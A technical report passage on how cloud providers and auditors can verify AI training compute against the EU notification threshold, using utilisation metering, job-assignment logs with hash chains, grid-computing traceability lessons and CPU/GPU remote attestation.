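A cautious provider can assume that every chip runs at its FP8 peak with 100% utilisation. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 1.4 million H100-hours, or about 650 chips for 90 days. The provider can therefore use billing records alone to rule out a notifiable run on its H100s by any tenant who rented fewer hours. For larger tenants, such as the one in the example, it needs better evidence.

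### Measuring what the chips did

For an empirical estimate, the provider measures utilisation instead of assuming it. Heim and colleagues describe one version in which the provider adds up each accelerator's core utilisation over time and multiplies the total by its peak capacity. An H100 running at 40% of its peak for 1,000 hours would perform about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

The readings can come from performance counters, circuits inside the chip that count events such as executed instructions. The provider may need a tool from the chip's vendor to read them, and has to know what the tool measures. Some common tools report only the share of time the chip was running any program, which can be 100% even when the chip is doing arithmetic at a fraction of its peak speed.

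Recomputation causes a subtler error. Developers usually publish utilisation as *model FLOP utilisation*, which counts only the operations that the model requires. Recomputing the whole forward pass adds a third to the chips' work, so a developer that does this and reports 40% is running its chips at 53% of their peak. A provider that reads 53% from the counters and applies it to the tenant's declared hours gets just over 10^25 FLOP. The tenant would then appear to have broken the rules, although its countable total is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

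Without usable counters, the provider can still measure how much data moves between the accelerator and its memory. To convert this into FLOP, it must know how many operations the program performs per byte moved, which depends on a payload the provider can't see. If memory traffic is 2 trillion bytes per second and the program performs 200 operations per byte, the chip is doing 400 TFLOP/s, or about 40% of its peak. At 100 operations per byte, the same traffic means 200 TFLOP/s.

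Network traffic between nodes is a weaker indicator of the amount of arithmetic, but it can show which nodes are working together. Heim and colleagues suggest using it to identify nodes that belong to the same job, and using traffic in and out of the cluster to check whether machines elsewhere took part.

A node draws considerably more power under load, so power readings distinguish working nodes from idle ones well, but power doesn't rise in simple proportion to the work done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this on NVIDIA A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) and concluded that power readings alone give only a weak upper bound on how much an uncooperative operator could compute.

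Heim and colleagues recommend estimating the rate of computing as well as the total. At 40% utilisation, the cluster in the example performs 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 18 days. A tenant that trains on the whole cluster for ten days and then leaves is still below the threshold, but the provider would see from the rate that the tenant could have finished the run elsewhere.

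### The developer's own estimate

The developer can also ignore the hardware and count the operations that its model requires. For a dense transformer, the usual kind of language model in its simplest form, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much, so another 4.

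Suppose that the tenant's declared model has 70 billion parameters and that the tenant trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Then

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) = 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP,

which matches the estimate from the hardware. It would have reached the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, P should include only the active ones. The formula leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens of a text to one another. The omitted part grows with the length of the text, but it usually makes little difference. Even for Llama 3.1 405B, which did about 5% of its training on very long texts, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25.

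Both methods predate the EU rules. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes them as ways of comparing published models, and researchers often had to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates still usually agreed and differed by at most a factor of two. A twofold difference is acceptable when comparing models across several orders of magnitude, but it is too large for the tenant in the example, who is only a factor of 1.3 below the threshold.

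The Frontier Model Forum considers the formula more precise and often preferable, and sees the hardware method as useful for a first assessment. Its version of the hardware method multiplies chip-days by peak speed without adjusting for utilisation, which would put the declared 15% of hours at 1.9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues instead recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. A provider normally has neither P nor D, so it can't use the formula.

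If the tenant does disclose them, the provider can compare the two results, but agreement is weak evidence that the tenant's figures are accurate. For example, a tenant that used 20% of the hours to train on 24 trillion tokens could declare 15% and 18 trillion. Because it understated both by the same factor, the two methods would still agree on a utilisation of 40%.

### Who holds the inputs

The table draws mainly on what Heim and colleagues found about the data providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify it.

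| Input | Who holds it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | Provider and tenant, through the bill | Very hard or impossible for the tenant to alter |
| Peak speed | Anyone with the datasheet | The right value depends on the number format, which the tenant chooses |
| Utilisation | The tenant; some providers have readings from inside the node | The tenant can misstate it, or change its workload to distort the readings |
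| Power and traffic between nodes | Provider | The tenant can change its workload to distort them |
| Parameters and tokens | Tenant | The tenant can state false numbers, which the provider normally can't check |

Heim and colleagues expect that a tenant would usually lose performance by distorting the readings. This would somewhat deter a company paying for 16,384 accelerators, but perhaps not one that only needs to hide 5% of its hours.

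If the cluster's operator is also the developer, it holds every input in the table, including the readings. Saleh (2026) warns in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs offer few readings an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced operator can modify or virtualise the chips. In that case, even the chip count needs independent confirmation, for example by an inspector who visits the building.

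### One total for many payloads

Even exact, trustworthy counters would give the provider only a total, not the amount each payload used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building verification into AI hardware, describes a developer that claims to use 80% of its own data centre's compute for inference and 20% for training, when the whole facility is being used for one large training run. Ordinary accounting might not detect the lie.

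One might hope to work out the division from the average utilisation, since training and serving load the chips differently. Let s be the share of hours spent on training. Then

average utilisation = s × (utilisation in training) + (1 − s) × (utilisation in other work).

Suppose the provider measures an average utilisation of 27% over the 90 days and knows that training runs at 40%. If the tenant trained for 15% of the hours, as declared, its other work must have averaged 24.7%. If it trained for 19.8% of the hours and reached the threshold, its other work must have averaged 23.8%. To tell the two cases apart, the provider would need to know the average utilisation of thousands of unidentified jobs to within one percentage point. No provider is likely to know that, and the tenant can shift the figure by changing how it serves its users.

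Chips that counted FLOP separately for each workload would help, but a tenant could still feed one workload's results into another as if they were ordinary data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this FLOP "laundering" and suggests adding the hash and amount of all outside data to the log of operations.

### Shared, idle and interrupted slots

Late binding also complicates the count of hours. When a scheduler puts two payloads on one GPU, the provider bills for a single GPU-hour, but the tenant's records may show an hour for each payload. The declared hours can then exceed the invoiced hours. The provider also can't split the utilisation readings between payloads, because according to Erben and colleagues, GPU utilisation can't be measured for more than one process at a time. When payloads use different number formats, Erben and colleagues recommend applying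 the peak speed of the smallest format to all of them. This rule is cautious but can produce false alarms. If the tenant in the example ran FP8 inference alongside its BF16 training on the same chips, the rule would double the estimate for the training to 1.5 × 10^25.

Idle slots cause the opposite problem. The tenant pays for a reserved node whether or not a job is running on it, and the theoretical estimate counts the idle hours as fully used. If 10% of the reservation were idle, the idle time would total 3.5 million GPU-hours, twice the margin in the example. A dishonest tenant could therefore hide its extra training by reporting those hours as idle. This lie is fairly easy to expose, because the provider's power readings would show that the nodes were working.

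Preemption means the scheduler stops a job to free its slots for a more urgent one. The job later resumes from its last checkpoint and repeats the work it had done since then. The provider's counters record the repeated steps twice, while the developer's formula includes those tokens once. A small job that saves its progress every six hours can lose almost six hours of work each time. Hardware failures have the same effect, but large training runs save often enough to lose little work. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced utilisation by only 1%.

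Restarts also use up hours while the software loads the weights and reconnects the nodes, and developers don't always report this time the same way. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for the stages that led to its released models. The list leaves out tests, retries, discarded runs and experimental branches, but for one stage it gives the full time the developers held the cluster, including startup and recovery. These choices are reasonable in a research report, but a cloud provider would bill the retries and discarded runs as ordinary hours, and the tenant could explain them only if it had recorded which job held each slot.

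## Logging which job ran in which slot

To explain its hours, a tenant has to connect the reservation to the nodes, slots, payloads and users. On a typical cluster no single log covers this whole chain, so an auditor has to join several:

1. The provider's allocation record connects the reservation to particular machines. It needs dates, because the provider may replace a broken node halfway through.
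2. The provider may identify a machine by serial number while the tenant's scheduler uses a host name, so somebody has to keep a list that matches the two.
3. The scheduler's log connects a node, or some of its GPUs, to a job for a stated period.
4. If that job only started another scheduler, the auditor turns to the inner scheduler's log, and continues until they reach a program that does the work itself.
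5. The payload's entry gives an account name, and the tenant's login records connect the account to a person.

The auditor matches most of these entries by time, so the clocks have to agree. If two clocks differ by ten minutes, the auditor can match a five-minute job to the wrong slot.

### An assignment record

The scheduler does this joining in advance by keeping an assignment record. It writes down the slot, payload and user together when the payload starts, and adds the time when the payload stops.

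Take the cluster with 16,384 H100s again, and suppose it has 2,048 nodes with eight GPUs each. The tenant could have trained its model in the declared 15% of the GPU-hours by using 512 nodes for 54 days, as a series of 18 three-day jobs. The record for the fifth job might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 20417 |
| Reservation | R-1, 1 March to 29 May 2026 |
| Slot | Nodes 1–512, GPUs 0–7 on each |
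| Job and attempt | Slurm job 48213, attempt 1 |
| Enclosing job | None; Slurm started the payload directly |
| Payload hash | 9f3c…e1a7, covering code, settings and container image |
| Checkpoints in and out | 71b0…4c44 and c2d9…880e |
| User | u-207 |
| Start and end | 22 March, 06:00 UTC, to 25 March, 06:00 UTC |
| How it ended | Completed |
| Declared as | Pre-training, model M-70 |
| Hash of the previous entry | 05ae…1fb3 |

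The job held 4,096 GPUs for 72 hours, or 294,912 GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation that comes to 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and 18 such jobs make up the declared 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The attempt number distinguishes runs of the same job, since a scheduler may restart a preempted job on different nodes under its old job number. The enclosing job is the outer job whose slot the payload runs in, such as a Slurm job that started a Ray cluster. If the log doesn't allow later edits, the scheduler has to write one entry at the start and another at the end, which the table combines.

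### How scientific grids traced jobs

Scientific grids have needed records of which job ran in which slot for almost twenty years. Their sites hosted pilots for research communities such as the ATLAS experiment, and one pilot could run payloads from many members under a single identity. If a payload was used to attack another machine, the site could identify the pilot but not the person responsible. The site roughly corresponds to a cloud provider, and the community to a tenant.

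The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) first wanted each site to know whose payload a pilot was running. *Pilot Jobs + glexec* (Gordon, 2008) presented a policy under which sites had to accept pilots and each payload had to run under its real user's identity. gLExec, a program with administrator privileges on each node, was the only candidate for switching identities. The pilot called gLExec, which checked that the site allowed the user and then ran the payload under a local account for that user. According to Nikhef's *FAQs and misconceptions about gLExec*, pilots had moved a site's "front door" to the individual node, and gLExec restored the site's control over who ran jobs there.

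A site's rules could require pilots to call gLExec, but the site couldn't technically force them to, as the Open Science Grid's *Using gLExec to improve security* (2008) acknowledged. Deployment was also slow. CERN's meeting records include a decision to suspend the identity switch for three months, until the end of February 2010. In the meantime, a site could ban an entire community because of problems with its payloads.

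EGI, a federation of European computing centres, had similar rules. Its policies, which WLCG quotes, required enough logging to identify the source of every action and the person who initiated it. Pilots had to link each payload to its owner and isolate users' jobs from one another. EGI (2014) also required logs to be collected centrally and kept for 90 days. *glideinWMS experience with glexec* reports that gLExec had been used on OSG for several years and on EGI more recently, but WLCG later concluded that most communities had not adopted gLExec.

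The communities switched to containers for isolation, choosing a tool called Singularity, which keeps payloads away from each other's files and processes. Brillault (2017), a member of EGI's security team, pointed out that Singularity doesn't connect payloads to user accounts. The communities had to use their own logs for that.

Recommendations that WLCG approved in 2019 accept this division. Given a time, a network address and a specific activity, the site must be able to identify the community and the pilot job. Given the pilot job as well, the community must be able to identify the payload and its user. It must also be able to list every pilot that ran a given user's payloads. WLCG thought this realistic because the communities already kept extensive logs for their own operations and, in a basic test in 2017, could all supply much of the information that the sites no longer could.

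More demanding exercises in 2019 went badly. Brillault (2019), in *Traceability Update*, reported that contacts were wrong, procedures were missing and a community had not kept its logs long enough. In an exercise between EGI and OSG, neither the sites nor the community managed to identify the malicious jobs. An earlier self-assessment had not revealed these problems, so an auditor has good reason to test a tenant's log with a real query instead of asking whether the tenant keeps one.

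In a later update from WLCG's *Traceability and Isolation WG*, CMS reported that it met all the requirements, while LHCb had not begun to use containers for isolation. ATLAS isolated its users' payloads but still ran them with the pilot's credentials. It had tried giving each pilot to a single user, which would have made tracing much simpler, but reverted because this slowed down job submission. By 2024, ALICE required every grid job to run in a container, according to Storetvedt (2024), in *Job pilot features and job isolation*. EGI (2022) still listed its old policy on multi-user pilots as approved, even though practice had changed.

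### Following one job back to its user

In *Assessing Traceability of User Jobs in Absence of End User Certificates* (2014), Padmanabhan, Altunay and Hill tested the whole tracing process on OSG. They picked harmless jobs at random, treated them as malicious, and tried to find each job's owner and the owner's other jobs.

Investigators started with the process ID of the suspicious process. They searched the pilot logs on that node for this ID, then compared the times, because computers reuse process IDs. In the matching pilot's log, they found which server had sent the payload and the job number on that server. The server's operator could then look up the account and the person who had logged in to it. Once a pilot had finished, its logs moved to a central server, where searching through the logs of many pilots could be tedious.

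The method worked, but Padmanabhan and colleagues found several weak points:

- The submission server kept only a 20-megabyte history file by default, which a busy server could overwrite before anyone needed it.
- When a preempted job restarted elsewhere, the history file lost the earlier machine. A fuller event log kept it, but the administrator had to search that log by hand.
- A malicious user who took over a pilot could overwrite its logs.
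- If a node kept no record of finished processes, the investigators could only narrow the search to one suspect per pilot, since each pilot ran one job at a time.

The software's developers fixed the first problem with a longer retention setting. The last problem has probably got worse, because the pilots that Mambelli and Swaminathan describe can run several payloads at once, so identifying the pilot may now leave several payloads as suspects.

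Padmanabhan and colleagues recommended keeping most logs for at least 30 days, preferably 90, and some for at least seven. This may be enough to investigate an attack, but it is far too short for an AI developer, who has to count training compute over a model's whole life. In the example, even a 90-day log would lose its first entries as soon as the reservation ended.

Fermilab, the US physics laboratory that hosted the test, accepted the results and opened its machines to pilots without user certificates. It then depended on the communities to identify their users. If a community did not cooperate, Fermilab could only block all its members. Padmanabhan and colleagues thought communities would cooperate to keep their access.

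That incentive works when the suspect is one member of an honest community, but in a compute audit the suspect may be the tenant that keeps the log. Grid experience is good evidence that a cooperative tenant can trace late-assigned jobs, though even cooperative communities failed when they didn't practise. It offers little reassurance about a tenant that wants to hide a training run.

### What pilot and site records each miss

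*Discovering Job Preemptions in the Open Science Grid* shows that two sets of records can describe the same work very differently. For more than 80 days, researchers queried OSG's central server once a minute for the status of every pilot. They counted about 1.96 million pilot jobs but 2.31 million separate runs, because some sites restarted pilots they had interrupted.

A restarted pilot kept the job number the site had given it, but received a new name and start time. In one extreme case, a site preempted the same pilot 123 times. A site log with one line per job number would record all those runs as one job, even though the payloads had changed and the node may have too.

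The pilots' status reports had different gaps. The study counted about 30% of the runs as ending in preemption, but that category also included hardware failures and payloads that used too much memory, because all of them looked the same from outside the site. Another 1.3% of the runs disappeared from the server and came back later, which suggests a network fault. A run that started and ended between two queries could leave no trace. The reports the study collected also gave the current payload's running time without identifying the payload.

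The study did not examine the sites' own logs. A site's batch scheduler should be able to record why it stopped a pilot, which would fill one gap, but it has no information about the payloads. An auditor therefore needs both the site's log and the payload log, each with the job number, attempt number and start time, to match the entries.

### What Slurm, Kubernetes and Ray keep

The schedulers on AI clusters can record most details of an assignment, but an administrator often has to enable this. The table gives their usual behaviour, which varies somewhat by version.

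| Scheduler | What it records | How long it keeps the record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm | With accounting on: job number, user, nodes, times and outcome | About five minutes after a job ends in the controller's memory; in the accounting database, indefinitely unless the administrator sets a limit | The job's script, unless the administrator chooses to store it |
| Kubernetes | With an audit policy: requests to the cluster's central server, with the account and time | Audit files for as long as the administrator sets; short event notices for one hour | Most of what happens inside a pod after it starts |
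| Ray | The command that started a job, its status and times, and a limited number of recent tasks | Until the head node stops, unless the tenant sets up outside storage | A verified user for each job, and older tasks |

Logging settings can affect whether an auditor can tell exactly where a job ran. Kubernetes can log requests at several levels, and the "metadata" level leaves out their content. When the scheduler binds a pod to a node, the request's content includes the node's name, so an auditor with only metadata-level logs would have to infer the name from other entries. Slurm's accounting normally records how many GPUs a job held on a node but not which ones, so two jobs that shared the node can be hard to tell apart in the provider's readings for each GPU.

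The largest gap comes from long Slurm jobs that only start a Ray cluster. If such a job holds 64 nodes for 30 days, Slurm records 368,640 GPU-hours under one job number, and by default Ray's records of the payloads disappear when the head node shuts down. Five such jobs would total 1.8 million GPU-hours, more than the 1.7 million that separate the example tenant from the notification threshold.

The tenant can close this gap by copying each Ray job into the assignment log as it starts, with the Slurm job number in the "enclosing job" field. This mostly requires setting up storage and a small export program. However, a payload may download and run further code without going through any scheduler, in which case the log lists only the program that downloaded it. Hardware-signed measurements of the loaded code are one possible solution.

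### Altered entries and missing entries

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the scheduler wrote them. It is complete if the scheduler wrote an entry for every payload. Auditors need both, but cryptography can secure only integrity.

The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the one before it. If e(n) is the nth entry, h(n) is its hash and H is the hash function, then

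h(n) = H(h(n−1), e(n)).

It works as follows:

1. The scheduler writes the first entry and hashes it together with an agreed starting value.
2. It hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and continues in this way down the log.
3. At the end of the day, the tenant sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as the provider.
4. The outsider records when it arrived. A timestamping service goes further by signing the hash together with the time, so that anyone can check the date later.
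5. When the auditor receives the log, they recompute every hash and compare the results with the ones the outsider holds.

If the tenant changes, removes or inserts an entry after giving the hash to an outsider, all the later hashes change and no longer match the outsider's copy. An outsider must hold this copy because a tenant that keeps both the log and the hashes can rewrite an old entry and recompute everything after it in a few seconds.

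The timestamp proves that the entries existed by a certain time, but not that the scheduler wrote them when the jobs ran. With a daily hash, the tenant has up to a day to alter entries before they are hashed. Sending a hash every few minutes would shorten that window and use almost no bandwidth, since a hash is usually only 32 bytes. A tenant could also keep two different logs and send their hashes to different outsiders, so the provider and auditor should compare the hashes they receive.

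Missing entries are much harder to deal with. Suppose the tenant in the example ran 24 of its three-day training jobs instead of 18, for a total of 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. If it logged only 18 of them, the hash chain would still be valid, because the chain contains only the entries added to it. Consecutive sequence numbers don't help, because the tenant's software can leave a job out of the log without skipping a number.

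An auditor can make jobs harder to omit by requiring the log to account for every GPU during every hour of the reservation, including idle time. The six missing jobs would then leave 512 nodes unexplained for 18 days. The tenant would have to fill the gap with a false entry, for example by recording the nodes as serving users. The auditor could test that specific claim against other evidence, such as power readings or re-runs of recorded network traffic, but couldn't tell from the log alone that it was false.

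The grids' drills suggest another test that takes little effort. The auditor picks a node and a time from the provider's records and asks the tenant to identify the payload and user within, say, a day. The auditor could also submit a small job and check that it appears in the log. In notes from a WLCG meeting, one participant describes a test job that requested a nonexistent file from a web server, so that the server's log showed where the job had run. Such tests can uncover broken logging, short retention and staff who don't know where to look. They would not uncover a second scheduler run by a dishonest tenant, because the auditor's job would never pass through it.

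### Who should keep the log

The tenant is the natural party to keep the log, since its scheduler already has the information and the records are small. At one kilobyte per entry, a million assignments fit in a gigabyte. But the tenant can enter false records or lose the log through carelessness. If the tenant sends hashes of the log to an outsider, it can't later change the entries undetected, though the outsider can't restore a log that the tenant has deleted. An auditor should treat the hours covered by a lost log as unexplained.

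If the provider receives a copy of every entry, the tenant can't lose or rewrite that copy later. The provider can also compare the entries with its own node records immediately, while both sides still remember what happened. If the provider manages the scheduler, it can write the outer entries itself, which makes them much harder for the tenant to falsify. However, the provider may compete with the tenant, and its copy offers no protection if the two collude or are the same company.

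Sending the entries to an independent auditor as they appear would protect better against collusion. However, the auditor would have to run a service continuously and would hold a detailed history of several developers' research, which would be an attractive target for thieves. When the tenant runs the scheduler, the auditor's copy is also no more accurate than the tenant's, because the same software produces both.

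A reasonable compromise is for the tenant to keep the full log, the provider to keep the node records, and a timestamping service that neither owns to receive the hashes. If the operator is also the developer, only the timestamping service remains independent.

### Hiding fields without losing the check

The log raises the same confidentiality problem as the declaration, and its entries also show how many people work on a model, how often experiments fail and when a large run begins. The tenant can hide most of this by hashing each field separately and giving the outsider only the hashes.

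Hashing alone doesn't hide a field that has few possible values. The declaration form has eight classes of work, so anyone could hash all eight and see which result matches. The scheduler should add a long random number to each field before hashing it, and the tenant should keep these numbers secret. This makes guessing infeasible, even for a short user name.

The scheduler combines the hashes of all the fields into the entry's hash, which it adds to the chain. Suppose an auditor wants to know only what class of work job 48213 was. The tenant reveals "pre-training", the random number for that field and the hashes of the other fields. The auditor recomputes the field's hash, the entry's hash and the chain up to the next timestamp. If everything matches, the tenant gave the same answer when it wrote the entry. This method, called selective disclosure, keeps the user and checkpoints hidden.

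The auditor can't add up or search hidden fields, so some fields have to stay visible. Slots and times are the best ones to leave visible, because the auditor needs them to check that the log covers every hour. The random numbers used to hide fields also make the same user look different in every entry. If the auditor wants to find all the jobs of one user or model, the tenant has to use a fixed pseudonym, such as u-207, and reveal that field in every entry. If a tenant refuses to reveal a hidden field or claims to have lost its random number, the entry proves very little, and the auditor should count its hours as unexplained.

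## Attesting the code that a slot loads after it starts

The payload hash in an assignment record comes from the tenant's own scheduler, which could record the hash of one program and start another. With remote attestation, the processor keeps hashes of the software that the machine has loaded and signs them with a key that the tenant can't extract. An auditor can then compare the signed hash with the declared one without seeing the code.

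### How a machine attests its software

Cloud customers mostly use attestation with confidential virtual machines. In these, the trusted execution environment is a whole virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory so that the provider can't read it. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how TDX produces a report. An audit of one node would go roughly like this:

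1. Intel certifies a signing key that belongs to one particular processor. All later trust depends on this hardware, so engineers call it the root of trust.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents. This is the launch measurement. The firmware then hashes the operating system before handing over control.
3. The auditor sends the machine a random number, so that the tenant can't answer with an old report.
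4. The virtual machine requests a report that contains the measurements and the random number. A separate protected program on the host signs it.
5. The auditor checks the signature against Intel's certificates and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of software the auditor has approved.

If everything matches, the auditor has good evidence that a genuine Intel processor started the approved software.

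Customers normally use this procedure to protect themselves from the cloud provider. In a compute audit, the auditor may suspect the tenant, who usually chooses the software in the virtual machine. The auditor therefore has to approve a machine image that the tenant can't subvert from inside, for example one with no administrator login.

### Why the launch report misses the payload

All 2,048 nodes in the example cluster might start from the same image, which contains an operating system, a GPU driver and Slurm's background program. Their launch measurements would then be identical, because each accurately records the slot before it receives a job. A node that starts on 1 March and joins training job 48213 on 22 March would have the same launch measurement as a node that serves users for the whole 90 days.

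One solution is to start a new virtual machine for every payload. Google's Confidential Space works roughly this way. It runs a single container on a locked-down operating system, and Google's attestation service issues a signed token that includes the container's hash and launch arguments. This effectively makes late binding early again. It suits long training jobs, but a tenant with thousands of short experiments would lose a lot of time starting machines. And if the container only starts a Ray cluster, the token would not identify the code that the cluster loads later.

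### Measuring the payload when it arrives

If the slot keeps running between payloads, the simplest precaution is to admit only signed container images. A reviewer whom the auditor trusts signs the image's hash, and the software that starts containers refuses any image without a valid signature. This check has to run inside the measured virtual machine, because the tenant controls the Kubernetes server and could switch off a check there. Even then, most machine-learning containers include Python, which will run any script the tenant puts on shared storage, so the signature doesn't necessarily cover the work the tenant does in the container.

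A stronger method uses a small program in the launch image, often called an agent, that hashes each payload before starting it. The agent adds the hash to a runtime register, which software can extend but not overwrite. The register works like the hash chain in the assignment log, except that the processor holds the latest value, so the tenant can't rewrite an old entry and recompute the rest. For job 48213, each of the 512 nodes would do the following:

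1. The agent receives the payload from Slurm and hashes its script, settings and container image.
2. It extends the register with the result, 9f3c…e1a7, and writes the same hash to an ordinary log.
3. It starts the payload.
4. When the auditor asks, the processor signs a new report that includes the register. The auditor recomputes the chain from the log and compares the two values.

If they match, the log lists every payload that the agent has measured since the machine started, in the right order.

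TDX has four runtime registers in addition to the launch measurement. The firmware and operating system use some of them, but there is normally room left for payload measurements. SEV-SNP reports contain a launch measurement but no equivalent registers. SEV-SNP users often add a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in ordinary computers. It runs in a protected part of the virtual machine, and the auditor has to trust it as well.

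The log is complete only if every program has to go through the agent. If the tenant can log in and start a program by hand, the register doesn't change, so the log still matches it even though that program is missing. The agent also has to hash scripts. To the operating system, Python is the program and the script is just a file that Python reads, so an agent that hashes only programs would record the same hash for every Python job.

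A restart also clears the registers, so a tenant could shut down an approved machine, use the hardware for three days with a different image, and then start the approved machine again. For a similar problem with firmware, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* requesting reports at random times or adding a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

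The agent can also give each payload its own identity. It creates a new cryptographic key pair and includes a hash of the public key in the signed report. The payload then uses the private key to sign the checkpoints it saves and the connections it opens, which links them to the measured code. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIRE first identifies the node it is running on. It then looks up a process's attributes, such as its user account or container image, and issues a short-lived certificate if they match a registered entry. In an ordinary installation these attributes come from the operating system and Kubernetes, so an auditor would want SPIRE to run inside the measured machine. The certificate should expire when the payload ends, because otherwise the next payload in the slot could use it.

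Finally, a key server can hold the keys to encrypted data or model weights and release them only if the signed report contains an approved hash. An unapproved program might still start, but it couldn't read the data. This works only when someone other than the tenant controls the keys. A tenant with its own unencrypted copy of the training data can ignore the key server.

### A working system for machine-learning processes

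Schambach and colleagues combined several of these steps in ENCLAVEX. They wanted to protect users from Kubernetes cluster administrators, who can open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine.

ENCLAVEX uses a module in the guest operating system's kernel, and attestation of the virtual machine covers this module. Once the virtual machine and its GPU have passed attestation, an attestation service gives the module a signing key. ENCLAVEX then hashes the machine-learning program, the module signs the hash, and the service checks the hash against the user's policy. If the policy allows the program, the service releases the decryption keys.

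For an audit, the auditor would have to write the policy, because a tenant who wrote it could approve any program. ENCLAVEX also protects secrets rather than producing a complete list of payloads. A program that needs none of the protected keys does not have to contact the service.

Attesting the virtual machine and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and attesting the program added only 0.015 seconds. However, the test program did nothing except exit, and the researchers installed the signing key by hand. They also skipped the processor's signature check, because the standard tool couldn't verify their pre-production processor, and skipped some GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognise. Hashing a real training container of tens of gigabytes would take longer, but even several minutes would hardly matter for a three-day job.

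### What a GPU report covers

The GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic in a training job, and they need their own attestation report. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Much of the design is secret, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from open-source drivers, patents and intercepted messages.

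NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key from its secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses that key to sign the report. The verifier checks a chain of certificates from this second key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked.

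The report has 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, plus information identifying the driver and firmware versions. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. An auditor can conclude that the GPU is genuine, that it is in confidential mode and that its firmware and driver are known versions.

The components that Gu and colleagues describe do not include the user's own code. Throughout a job, the CPU sends the GPU small programs called kernels to run. The GPU's report would look the same whether those kernels trained a model or served one, so the auditor has to infer what the GPU did from the code that the agent measured on the CPU.

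That inference can fail. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's software doesn't check that the kernel it sends to the GPU is the intended one. An attacker who finds a flaw in the program could substitute another legitimate kernel, or change the number of threads so that the same kernel computes something different. GPU memory also doesn't separate code from data, so a GPU can execute data that a program wrote there.

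WarpGuard, which most of these researchers built at NVIDIA, records each kernel launch and compares the kernel and its settings with a list of what the program may run at that point. It also traces the execution path within the kernel. The prototype runs on a small embedded board meant for uses such as robotics. WarpGuard trusts the operating system and the GPU driver, so it wouldn't stop a tenant that controls both.

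Confidential mode can also make metering harder. Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers from the host and found that enabling confidential mode reduced the share returning a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%. On newer GPUs, NVIDIA's profiling tools stop tracing kernels in confidential mode, because detailed timings could leak protected data. A provider that meters its tenants through performance counters should check which counters still work in this mode before it requires attestation.

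### Confidential computing on several GPUs

Gu and colleagues report that newer NVIDIA software allows confidential computing across several Hopper GPUs in the same machine, though they couldn't use several GPUs on their own test system. The software encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but, for performance reasons, leaves traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted. In an April 2026 survey, Ansari cited an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues and called the lack of multi-GPU support the central limitation of GPU confidential computing, but this was already out of date for GPUs in the same machine.

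Blackwell, the next generation, can also encrypt NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) reports tests of the same jobs with and without confidential mode on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. The table also includes the single-GPU results from Schambach and colleagues.

| Job | GPUs | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model (Schambach and colleagues) | One H200 | 35–63% |
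| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Serving a 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | One B200 | Mostly around 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, patched software | Four or eight B200s | 1.5% or about 3% |
| Training in a 16-bit format | Eight B200s | 11–13% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in an 8-bit format | Eight B200s | 24% |

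The large overhead on a single B200 arose mainly because the serving software had to wait for each encrypted copy from the GPU to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved this copying to a background task, which removed most of the overhead. The same waiting may explain part of the H200 result.

The overhead is harder to reduce for training because it comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. If the example tenant's 16-bit training slowed down by 13%, it would take 61 days instead of 54, and utilisation would fall from 40% to about 35%. An auditor who still assumed 40% would estimate 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 7.6 × 10^24. That error is a large part of the gap between the correct figure and the EU threshold.

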